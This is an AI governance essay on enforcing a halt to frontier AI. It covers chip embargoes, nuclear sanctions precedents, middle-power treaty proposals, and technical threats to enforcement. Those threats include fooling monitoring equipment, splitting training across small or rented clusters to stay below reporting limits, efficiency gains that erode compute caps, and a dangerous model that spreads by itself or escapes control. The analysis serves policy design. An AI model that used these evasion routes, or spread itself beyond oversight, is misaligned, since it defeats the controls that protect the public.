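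Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Roughly half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts.

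If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would reach around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's. Even smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied would raise that to only 11%. By then its weak processors would limit it almost as much as the memory shortage, and Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei plans to work around this by stacking layers of circuits, but it won't use the technique in its AI chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to do something similar with denser circuits.

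Chinese accounts are more optimistic. *Can China's chips power its AI boom?*, in the state newspaper Global Times, dismisses the idea that China depends on smuggled chips. It cites 2,000 Chinese processors running close to full capacity in the city of Wuxi, a small number by the standards of frontier AI. Meituan, a delivery company, is a stronger example. It says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that DeepSeek is planning a one-gigawatt data centre full of Huawei chips, which could begin operating in late 2027 or early 2028.

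A holdout can defeat an arms-control regime without catching up with Nvidia, because it needs only enough chips to build the system that the regime is meant to prevent. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year. That would be far less than Nvidia's output but about three times as much computing power as all of China has today. So the United States can probably keep China behind after 2030, but by then it could have lost the ability to keep China below a fixed, dangerous level of computing power, or earlier if that level turns out to be low.

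### Installed chips keep running

An embargo stops the flow of new chips. It does nothing to the stock already installed, so its effect builds up gradually.

Suppose a state's stock of computing power would have doubled every d months. After t months it would have been 2^(t/d) times as large as at the start. If a complete cutoff freezes the stock instead, the state has

2^(−t/d)

of what it would otherwise have had. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the growth of the world's total AI computing capacity as 2.6-fold in a year, which means that it doubles about every 8.7 months. China's growth may be slower. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress expects the computing power available to China to rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, a doubling about every 13 months.

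| Months after the cutoff | Share left if the stock would have doubled every 8.7 months | Share left if it would have doubled every 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62% | 73% |
| 12 | 38% | 53% |
| 24 | 15% | 28% |
| 36 | 6% | 15% |

An embargo would therefore take one to two years to deprive a state of most of the computing power it would otherwise have had. If it began when a rival was six months from a breakthrough, the rival would still have well over half of the computing power it was expecting.

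The formula assumes that the state makes no chips and that old ones keep working. The Institute for Progress finds that developers have used each generation of chips for frontier training for roughly four years. Domestic production reduces the loss from an import cutoff, while reliance on rented chips increases it, because a foreign data centre can cut off a customer overnight. About a million of China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents are rented abroad. If China lost all of these at once and could import nothing, it would have 3.6 million left. Adding a year of production at Huawei's 2026 level would bring the total to about 4.5 million, roughly half the forecast 8.8 million.

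A cutoff of new chips would limit a state's capacity to run AI models more than the table implies. Newer chips have improved faster at running AI agents than at raw arithmetic, and Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. After twelve months without new chips, a state would have 22% of its expected capacity.

China could also make better use of the chips it already has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's stock of chips from the computing work they do, assuming that about 20% are busy at any moment. That share is a guess, and the estimate would range from 1.9 million H100-equivalents if the true share were 30% to 5.6 million if it were 10%. If the guess is even roughly right, a government that took control of idle chips and got 40% of them working could make up for about a year of lost growth.

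Even half the expected stock of chips would provide substantial computing power. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for H100s, a site the size of Horinger could perform the 5×10^26 operations that went into Grok 4 in about ten weeks. It would pass the limit in their draft treaty, 10^24 FLOP, in less than four hours. DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips suggests that both would take longer in practice, perhaps much longer. Still, no plausible shortage of new chips could enforce a limit that low on a country with dozens of large data centres. An embargo might persuade such a country to let inspectors in, or prevent it from building models much larger than today's, but it cannot replace inspections.

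### Sanctions against nuclear programmes

States have much more experience of using economic pressure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Most of the well-known attempts failed, but the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions have also had successes that are hard to see.

Miller argues that sanctions are mostly imposed on the states they are least likely to stop. A government considering building a bomb can work out in advance what it would lose. If it depends heavily on the United States for trade and protection, and believes the threat, it never starts a programme, and nobody records this as a success for sanctions. The governments that go ahead have little to lose, so sanctions fail against them. Miller dates the effect to the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that cut off aid to states acquiring the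 means to make nuclear explosives. Using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, he found that states dependent on the United States became less likely to seek nuclear weapons after that, while sanctions rarely ended programmes already under way.

South Korea and Taiwan began their nuclear weapons work before those laws existed. South Korea started in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops, and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials threatened to hold up financing for a reactor and warned that the alliance was at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976. Taiwan gave up its plutonium work under similar pressure in 1976 and 1977, but later resumed it in secret. It stopped for good only in 1988, after one of its nuclear scientists defected to the United States with the evidence and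 Washington insisted that Taiwan shut down the reactor involved.

Pakistan was harder to stop because the United States kept needing its help. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and American aid soon resumed because arms for the Afghan resistance went through Pakistan. The United States imposed sanctions again in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, but Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. North Korea had almost no trade with the United States to lose, and China, which did have leverage, was unwilling to risk the North Korean government's collapse. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept building them under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world.

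These cases partly support the argument that threats work best if they are credible before a state begins a nuclear weapons program. But South Korea and Taiwan had already begun theirs when they gave in. They did so because they could not defend themselves without the United States, whereas Pakistan and North Korea did not depend on it in this way. Dependence on the United States seems to have mattered at least as much as timing.

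For AI, the states most like South Korea and Taiwan are those that rely on American chips and protection and have no frontier programme yet. A credible threat might well prevent proliferation by keeping them from starting one. China already has a programme and no American protection. It depends on the United States only for chips, and it is spending heavily to end that dependence. So the nuclear record gives little reason to think that trade penalties alone would make China accept a halt, even now, and still less reason to expect them to work on the United States.

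### Does using the leverage use it up?

Critics of the export controls argue that they are creating the competitor they were meant to hold back. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues this, citing Huawei's efforts to rebuild the entire chip supply chain inside China, and puts the cost to American and allied firms at hundreds of billions of dollars. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI computing, according to Epoch AI. By May 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that the company had largely conceded that market. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* quotes Huang and also cites a Reuters report that Beijing has told new state-funded data-centre projects to use only Chinese chips.

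Supporters of export controls reply that China would be pursuing self-sufficiency in chips anyway. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that selling China more chips would do little to slow that effort. Chinese demand far exceeds what Huawei can make, so imported chips would add to Chinese ones instead of replacing them. The equipment market offers some support for this view. Chinese firms are developing their own machines for bonding layers of chips together, even though the United States does not restrict foreign sales of most such machines. However, these firms may be expecting restrictions soon.

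Both sides have a point, but over different periods. Huawei now has enough customers but is short of memory and advanced machines, and losing Nvidia as a competitor doesn't give it either. So for the next few years, the controls probably deprive China of more computing power than they help it gain. Over a longer period, the protected market should matter more. Chinese developers who have no alternative to Huawei's chips find the faults in its software and help fix them, which is largely how Nvidia's software became so good. Once the memory shortage eases, Huawei will have experienced customers ready to buy whatever it can make.

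Imposing export controls also uses up leverage, regardless of how many chips China can make itself, because a government cannot threaten a penalty it has already imposed. China has lived without Nvidia's best chips since 2022, so threatening to withhold them now adds little to what China would lose by refusing an agreement. The United States can still tighten its controls where gaps remain, or offer to lift them in exchange for restraint.

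The offer to lift export controls is probably worth most in the next few years, while Huawei's output is still small. It may already be worth less than Americans assume, since Beijing turned down the H20 chip when it was available. The United States has also used some of this bargaining power for other purposes. In November 2025, after trade talks with China, it suspended for one year a rule that extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025).

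If a state accepted chips as a reward for limiting AI and later left the agreement, it would have more computing power than before. Under an arrangement like the MIRI draft, the chips could go only to declared sites, where China could use them to run existing models but not to train stronger ones. The offer would then depend on the same inspections it was supposed to persuade China to accept.

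## How could a coalition without the superpowers put pressure on them?

The United States could offer China chips in exchange for restraint. Middle powers have less to offer, and they would have to influence both superpowers to stop a race. Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens wrote two papers on middle powers. The first describes what happens to them if nobody prevents a race. The second, which contains the timing argument, proposes a treaty that they could start without either superpower.

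### Betting on a patron

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* assumes that states fail to agree on limits and that AI systems take over the main work of AI research. Under these assumptions, it predicts that the superpowers would race for superintelligence, with one of three results. One superpower could win and permanently dominate everyone else. The one falling behind could attack while it still can, starting a major war. Or the developers could lose control of their AI, and humanity would die out or permanently lose power.

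Middle powers can't afford to compete in the race to build advanced AI, and the authors doubt that any of them could stop it alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chips or the machines that make them, but only until the superpowers built their own supply chains, which the authors expect to take "a handful of years". Middle powers with large nuclear arsenals could threaten to use them. But they would struggle to define which advance in AI would trigger an attack, and they couldn't carry out the threat gradually, so a superpower might well assume they were bluffing.

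A middle power could instead ally itself with one superpower and hope that its ally wins, a strategy that has been called the "Vassal's Wager". Chatham House, a British think tank, describes a similar policy more favourably, in which a state commits fully to one superpower's AI in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs.

An ally's bet on its patron succeeds only if the patron wins the race, avoids a war, keeps control of its AI, and then respects the ally's sovereignty when nobody could force it to. If the ally gives its patron a 60% chance of winning, and gives each of the other conditions an 80% chance given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 31%.

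That calculation slightly undervalues the wager, because a war or a loss of control could ruin neutral countries too. Choosing a patron may be a better bet than neutrality. The case for trying to stop the race depends on showing that both options are worse, which is true only if middle powers have a reasonable chance of stopping it.

### A treaty with penalties fixed in advance

Amadori and his co-authors designed their treaty to work alongside an inspection system such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted. They ask how a coalition could get other states to accept such rules when few have joined.

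Members would restrict trade with non-members from the beginning by controlling exports of AI hardware and software and limiting imports of AI services. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for such trade rules.

Members would impose penalties on anyone who pursued dangerous AI research outside the inspection system. The penalties would start with tighter export controls and escalate to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

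The coalition would decide in advance which research counted as a breach and what penalty would follow, and all members would then act together. A superpower could therefore foresee the penalty for each further step. Acting together is also meant to protect the members. If the Netherlands alone stopped selling chipmaking machines, it would face all the retaliation, whereas a large coalition could spread the damage among its members.

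None of this would start until the signatories accounted for at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. Before then, a government could sign without immediately antagonising a superpower or paying for sanctions too weak to matter. Each signature would also show other governments that they would not be acting alone.

### Who would have to join

The International Monetary Fund projects world GDP of about $128 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates, so the treaty needs members with a combined GDP of $25.6 trillion. United Nations projections, reproduced in INED's *All countries*, put world population at 8.3 billion, so the members also need a combined population of 1.66 billion.

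The obvious founders are the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia. Their combined GDP of $38.3 trillion, or 30% of the world total, would meet the GDP threshold, and the EU and the United Kingdom would meet it by themselves. But the six have only about 760 million people, 900 million short of the population threshold. Recruiting more rich countries would barely help, because all the advanced economies apart from the United States contain just 9.6% of the world's people, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

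| Signatories | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same six and India | 33% | 27% | Yes |
| The same six with Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Mexico | 35% | 19.7% | No |
| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea | 4% | 1% | No |
| United States and China | 42% | 21% | Yes |

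Adding India alone would close the population gap, since it has nearly 1.48 billion people according to Worldometer's *Most populous countries*. Without India or a superpower, the six would need at least four more members, because even Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria together would leave them about 110 million people short. Adding Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Mexico would leave them some 20 million short, and adding the Philippines as a fifth would be enough.

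The six would still pass, by a smaller margin, if GDP were measured at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices. India's share of world GDP would rise from 3% to 8%.

India could therefore demand major concessions in return for joining. It might not see itself as a middle power, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars still dispute the label. It also might not want to give up the chance of catching up with the leaders in AI.

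A bigger problem, shown in the bottom half of the table, is that the EU and India could bring the treaty into force without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, and so with only part of the supply chain behind them. The three places with the strongest hold over chip supply would fall far short on both tests. A large population may give a coalition legitimacy, but it does little to help the coalition stop a data centre. A third test, based on members' share of chip production and chipmaking equipment, would make the coalition much more likely to have leverage when the penalties began.

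### Why membership might snowball

The authors expect the coalition's growth to attract more members, because each new member enlarges the market that outsiders lose access to. Eventually, they think, each superpower would see that the other could join and turn the whole coalition against it. Racing would then look riskier than cooperating, and both might join.

A rough calculation shows how hard the early stage would be. Suppose a country loses trade with the coalition if it stays out, and suffers retaliation from the superpowers if it joins. Let s be the coalition's share of the world economy and h the share of the superpowers outside it. Let b and r be the harm that the coalition and the superpowers do, relative to their size. If trade were all that mattered, the country would join when

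b × s > r × h

The United States and China have 42% of the world economy. When the coalition has only 20%, the harm it does to outsiders relative to its size (b) must be at least 2.1 times the harm the superpowers do to joiners relative to theirs (r). At 30%, the required minimum falls to 1.4. If China then joined, the coalition would have 47% of the world economy against America's 26%, and the minimum would fall to about 0.55. Most of the pressure on other countries to join would therefore come from getting one superpower to change sides.

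This calculation leaves out the fear of extinction, which would give some governments more reason to join. But it also overstates the pressure on them, because members would impose no penalties until the treaty took effect, so the founders would have to sign without that pressure. Members would also reserve the heaviest penalties for states doing dangerous AI research, so Nigeria and Indonesia, which have no frontier programmes, would lose little by staying out. The treaty would need populous countries like these most if India refused to join.

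China might be easier to win over than the United States, since the country that is behind gains more from stopping a race. If China joined, the United States would find it much harder to refuse. However, this would also confirm what Dodge and Hochberg already suspect, that China wants a treaty mainly to slow its rival down. Japan and South Korea would hesitate to join China in sanctions against the United States, which defends them.

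The paper acknowledges that the coalition has to form before a superpower's leaders believe superintelligence is within reach, because after that even complete isolation may not sway them.

The proposed treaty's design uses up some of the time before the superpowers can build their own supply chains. The entry threshold protects early signatories, but it also warns the superpowers that an embargo may be coming, and Chinese companies have shown that they will stockpile parts before controls take effect. Once an embargo begins, cutting off new chips takes a year or two to deprive a state of most of its expected computing power. If governments took three years to negotiate and ratify the treaty, even an immediate embargo would do serious damage only four or five years after talks began. That is roughly the "handful of years" in which the proposal predicts the superpowers will build their own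 supply chains.

### Retaliation and the temptation to leave

The United States could retaliate by cutting off AI services. It did something similar in June 2026, for other reasons. According to Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos, and the company had to disable both. *AI geopolitics*, from the Italian business school SDA Bocconi, presents the block as a warning to companies that rely on access to such models.

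Some governments might conclude from this that they can't risk offending Washington, and others that they can't keep depending on it. The treaty would push them towards the second view, because its import rules would require members to restrict American AI services themselves. Washington would then have less to take away, but members would already have suffered much of the harm of losing those services.

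A coalition would have less to lose by pressuring the superpowers if its members had their own AI. Many middle powers hope to gain an advantage in some part of the industry, such as chips, energy or talent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* argues that this is unlikely to free them from the superpowers if frontier models keep requiring huge amounts of money, energy and computing power.

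Members could fairly easily afford to share the cost of economic retaliation. If American tariffs cost South Korea 3% of its GDP, or about $67 billion, the six founders could cover the whole loss with less than 0.2% of their combined GDP. They would still have to agree on the payments, which is never simple.

The coalition's members could not replace American military protection. South Korea relies on it against North Korea, and much of Europe relies on it against Russia. In the 1970s, the United States used this kind of dependence to stop South Korea's nuclear programme, and it could do the same to keep South Korea supplying chip parts. Taiwan would be in the worst position, because it would have to withhold chips from the country it counts on for help against China. The treaty would also need a special arrangement to include Taiwan, since most governments don't recognise it as a state.

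Washington could split the coalition by offering one member at a time an exemption from tariffs, better access to AI or a stronger security guarantee, instead of punishing every member. The first to accept would gain the most, and every departure would leave the others more exposed. EU sanctions also need the unanimous agreement of the bloc's 27 governments, so winning over one of them could be enough to block the joint response the plan depends on.

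When a commenter on an online forum raised the problem of separate American deals, Amadori acknowledged that the first version of the proposal had not dealt with it. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties might hold the coalition together once it existed, but they would also make governments more nervous about signing.

Amadori's main answer to the risk that Washington would tempt members away was that leaders must truly believe in the danger. A government would be hard to tempt if it thought that even the best outcome of the race was an America so dominant that its own state had effectively ceased to exist. This seems right, but it makes the coalition depend on a conviction that few governments have shown and that would have to survive elections in dozens of countries. Amadori thinks awareness campaigns could help, since most people don't know that AI companies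 are trying to build superintelligence and would dislike the idea if they did.

The same commenter argued that American or Chinese leaders would accept enormous economic losses if they thought superintelligence was two to five years away. Amadori largely agreed, and said this was why he had included the right of self-defence. He would be surprised if states could form the coalition quickly enough to avoid ever using its penalties. In a bad case, he hopes sanctions would slow the superpowers and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. On this view, economic pressure would mainly delay the superpowers rather than bring them into the regime.

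### Leicht's objection

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, uses the proposal as evidence against any attempt to influence the superpowers from outside. He admires its honesty and agrees that a serious attempt would have to be about this drastic, which is why he thinks it cannot work. He calls it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps", with large rewards for any member that defects.

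A superpower targeted by the treaty can end the penalties by accepting inspections. Coalition members have no easy way to back down if imposing the penalties harms them more than they expected. They commit to their response in advance so that the superpowers will believe the threat, and they would lose that credibility if they quietly skipped a penalty. A treaty that let members back down would be easier for governments to sign, but the superpowers could also ignore it more easily.

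Leicht also thinks the proposal harms its own cause. Middle-power governments are short of money and worried about their standing, and he expects them to distrust advisers who want them to use their limited leverage on a global mission. He argues that Americans would see the proposal as an attempt to regulate their economy without asking their voters. People who work on AI safety in the United States are already accused of wanting to import European rules, and a prominent campaign for this treaty would make that charge harder to answer. It could also turn Washington against milder agreements.

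Leicht shares the treaty proposal's view that outside pressure works best early, but he believes the early period is over. He argues that foreign rules influence American companies most easily while senior politicians aren't paying attention, as happened with the EU's data-protection law. AI now gets plenty of attention. The EU's AI Act has been delayed repeatedly, and Leicht expects companies to enlist the American government against any part of it that becomes a real burden.

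The AI Act is reasonable evidence that a market regulator will struggle against Washington, but weaker evidence about a coalition that controls chip supplies. Leicht himself accepts that countries in the supply chain have real leverage. He thinks using it would be "economically suicidal", but they might use it anyway if AI damaged their economies or security badly enough. They would probably do so late, when the superpowers had the most to gain by carrying on.

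Instead, Leicht wants middle powers to protect themselves against criminals who misuse AI, prepare for the loss of jobs and income to foreign companies, and invest in defensive technology. He says this might one day make them strong enough to influence AI development after all.

In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson proposes a more aggressive way for middle powers to serve their national interests. They would help the United States beat China and demand guaranteed access to frontier AI in return. If Washington refused, they would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They could also host data centres, buy stakes in AI companies, and eventually insist on having the means to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

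Davidson's plan uses the same leverage as the treaty but asks for much less, since the United States could agree and keep its lead. Each middle power would also get something for itself, which reduces the temptation to defect. But the plan would support the race that Amadori and colleagues want to stop, and it would do little to reduce the danger of losing control of AI. Davidson wants middle powers to ask for a slowdown if the United States approaches total dominance, but thinks it might refuse. He agrees that waiting weakens middle powers, because their bargaining power shrinks as the United States pulls ahead.

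### Starting with the United States and China

Scher and colleagues start instead with an agreement between the two superpowers. As the table shows, the two alone could meet both of the middle-power treaty's entry tests. They also have most of the world's AI computing power, so their compliance would remove most of the danger before any other country signed.

Smaller states would be easier to bring into a regime founded by the United States and China. MIRI observes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with one or both of them. The founders could offer smaller states supervised computing time and technical help, and threaten trade restrictions or visa bans if they refused to join. They would also pay for most of the monitoring in the early years, when it would cost the most. The members of a middle-power coalition would instead have to put pressure on the countries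 they depend on.

An agreement between the superpowers would be hard to start because it must accommodate the strategic interests of both, as Scher and colleagues accept, and neither has shown that it wants one. The middle-power treaty aims to make them willing by penalizing refusal. The two approaches could therefore work together, and the treaty is designed with that in mind. But if middle powers angered Washington without hurting it much, they could make an agreement between the superpowers less likely.

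By June 2026, Miotti, who co-wrote the middle-power treaty, was urging the United States to ban superintelligence at home, lead an international prohibition, and use export controls and sanctions against countries outside it. He admits that there is little interest in international cooperation in Washington. If that changed, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could restrict chip supplies with American support instead of in defiance of the United States, which would remove the hardest part of the coalition's task.

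## Which technical changes would make a regime harder to enforce?

Inspectors have to find AI chips, tell what the chips are doing and stop forbidden training before it finishes, whether the regime is set up by the superpowers or by a coalition of middle powers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make this impossible. Five are political, such as the growing dependence of the public and the economy on AI. The other ten are technical and fall into three groups: governments could lose track of the hardware, a limit on training compute could stop working, or developers could create a dangerous model.

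Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help someone build a model that could, or be modified to do either. The table lists the technical developments without their political effects and merges two entries about chips.

| Development | Reversing it would be | May cause | Makes worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing or new chips escape tracking | Difficult | A dangerous model | Split training, efficiency gains, failed research limits |
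| Developers fool the monitoring equipment | Possible | A dangerous model | Split training |
| Developers split training across small sites | Difficult | A dangerous model | Efficiency gains, release of a dangerous model |
| Training becomes more efficient | Almost impossible | A dangerous model | Split training |
| New methods need far less training compute | Almost impossible | A dangerous model | – |
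| Limits on research fail | Difficult | Split training, efficiency gains, new methods | – |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Almost impossible | Its release, or a model that runs itself | Failed research limits |
| Someone releases or steals a dangerous model | Almost impossible | – | Failed research limits |
| A dangerous model spreads by itself | Almost impossible | – | – |

Some of the changes in the table can reinforce each other. If limits on research fail, training becomes more efficient, and a violator needs fewer chips to train a dangerous model. If that model can do AI research itself, restricting human researchers achieves much less, and training becomes even more efficient.

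Barnett rates only one of the ten technical developments as reversible, against three of the five political ones. These ratings are judgements, but the contrast is plausible because a government can change its mind about admitting inspectors, while a better training method can't be removed from researchers' knowledge.

### Chips that inspectors cannot find

Tracking chips looks manageable now because fairly few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Barnett points out that the number of missing chips matters more than their share of all chips, since a cheat needs only enough for one large training run. If inspectors lost track of 1% of Nvidia's output in 2026, the missing chips would have the computing power of about 230,000 H100s, nearly three times that of Huawei's site at Horinger. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold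 each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so if Nvidia's output kept pace, the same 1% would equal about 575,000 H100s a year later.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records for investigators to follow. A state that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile chips first, and a state with chips in secret military data centres may refuse to declare them. Even an honest government would struggle to prove to a rival that it had declared all its chips.

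New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Barnett wants governments to preserve that advantage by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment, and to encourage small customers to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead of buying chips. Encouraging renting has few drawbacks. Export restrictions are riskier because China could respond by building its own supply chain, which foreign inspectors would find harder to monitor than TSMC's.

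### Training across many small sites

Small clusters are the hardest to find, but they help a cheat only if they can train one model together.

The simplest way to train a model across several sites is to give each site a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. The sites then combine their changes and continue from the result. Ordinary training does this at every step, but with newer methods each site takes many steps between exchanges, so an internet connection may be enough. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the sites training INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Developers could lengthen the interval further to disguise the traffic. By 2026, participants had trained a model with 72 billion parameters together over the internet, according to Barnett.

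One of the 16-chip clusters that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Eight of them, costing about $4 million in total, would need three months if they worked together with no loss of efficiency. In practice, slow connections between the clusters would make cheating take longer.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses published experiments to simulate training spread across clusters too small to trigger monitoring. Its main result, according to MIRI's summary, is that a developer could pass 10^26 FLOP, the highest threshold in any current regulation, with less than $4 billion of hardware in such clusters. That cost would deter most companies, but not a government that badly wanted a frontier model.

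Splitting a training run across small clusters hides where the chips are, but someone still has to buy, power and repair them. At the prices above, $4 billion would pay for about 8,000 clusters. Rahman therefore recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and protection for whistleblowers. Limiting the memory of small clusters would also help, since each site needs enough to hold a copy of the model. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, although Barnett expects that competent adversaries might evade detection.

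Developers could also rent chips and divide a run between several cloud companies so that none of them handles enough computation to have to report it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting up payments to evade money-laundering rules. Cloud companies would find it hard to detect without sharing information about their customers. Enforcement is easier while frontier training needs tens of thousands of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. If a few dozen chips were enough, Mueller, a sceptic quoted in the same survey, would be about right that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take an unrealistic degree of control over all computers.

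### Cheaper training under a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed falls r-fold each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will drop below a limit of T FLOP after

t = log(C/T) / log(r)

years. Barnett gives a range for r of 3 to 60. Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the limit is 10^24, so training has to become a hundred times cheaper. That takes 4.2 years if r is 3 and 1.1 years if r is 60.

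After that, a run just below the ban's compute limit could produce the capability. Inspectors might still prevent it, since the MIRI draft requires their approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, but they would have to recognise what the run was for.

Small clusters would also become more dangerous. A cluster of 16 H100s would need almost 200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Once training took a hundredth of the compute, the cluster could produce the same capability in two years. After another year of progress, it would need eight months at the slow rate, or 12 days at the fast one.

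Governments could respond by lowering the limit from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP. This would keep it effective for another 4.2 or 1.1 years, depending on r, but would require inspecting far more ordinary research. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. Governments could instead reduce r, which is the purpose of the draft's restrictions on research. If the restrictions reduced r to 1.5, a hundredfold fall in the compute needed for training would take more than 11 years.

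### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

The low figure comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023, covering only pre-training. The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, Scher found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and fitted a line through them. The average across these lines, using subjective weights, was a 57-fold fall per year in the compute needed, but the median was 16-fold.

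Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some lines were based on only two or three models. A commenter objected that such scattered results show the method is unreliable. The commenter also noted that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models use more compute during inference, which a count of training compute excludes. Scher accepted these limits and forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance of a value between 2-fold and 200-fold.

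Other direct comparisons vary just as widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found reductions in required compute from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10, and called the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) also gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It acknowledges that this looks suspicious, since at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, a model almost six years older with a broadly similar design. Much of the gain probably came from better training data, including data written by stronger models.

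Some of the efficiency gain may also have come from scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced compute needs by less than 10-fold. Even with others from the literature, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, whereas earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They also compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer's efficiency advantage grew as the models improved, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one.

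If that pattern holds at larger scales, a cap on training would slow the technical progress that makes the cap harder to enforce, because much of the measured gain came from applying a few ideas in larger and larger runs. Small secret clusters would also benefit least from that progress. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and did not test better data or post-training, so they are weak evidence of what a cheater could do at 10^24 FLOP.

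| Basis of the estimate | Annual fall in compute | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Better designs and scaling, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | 2.2-fold | 5.7 |
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Best guess for all training (80% range) | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 2.0 (1.2 to 6.6) |
| Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025, median | 16-fold | 1.7 |
| The same, weighted average | 57-fold | 1.1 |

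The most recent figure in the debate is lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This figure mainly concerns the compute needed to run a model at a given level, so it does not directly test Barnett's range. Tadepalli also finds that existing estimates of efficiency progress disagree by an order of magnitude.

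Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate limits on abilities that models already have from limits on abilities that no model has yet. The fast rates describe how quickly others catch up after somebody has built a model with some ability, when they know that it is possible and can train on the model's outputs. A regime that tried to stop an existing ability from spreading should plan for those rates. Nobody can copy an ability that no model has yet, so a halt on superintelligence might stay enforceable for longer, perhaps several years, provided that AI systems did not speed up the research.

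### Running and copying a finished model

Training is the easiest stage to control because it takes so much hardware. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. The weights (the trained model's parameters) of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, so such a model would fit on a cluster that would not have to be registered under the MIRI draft.

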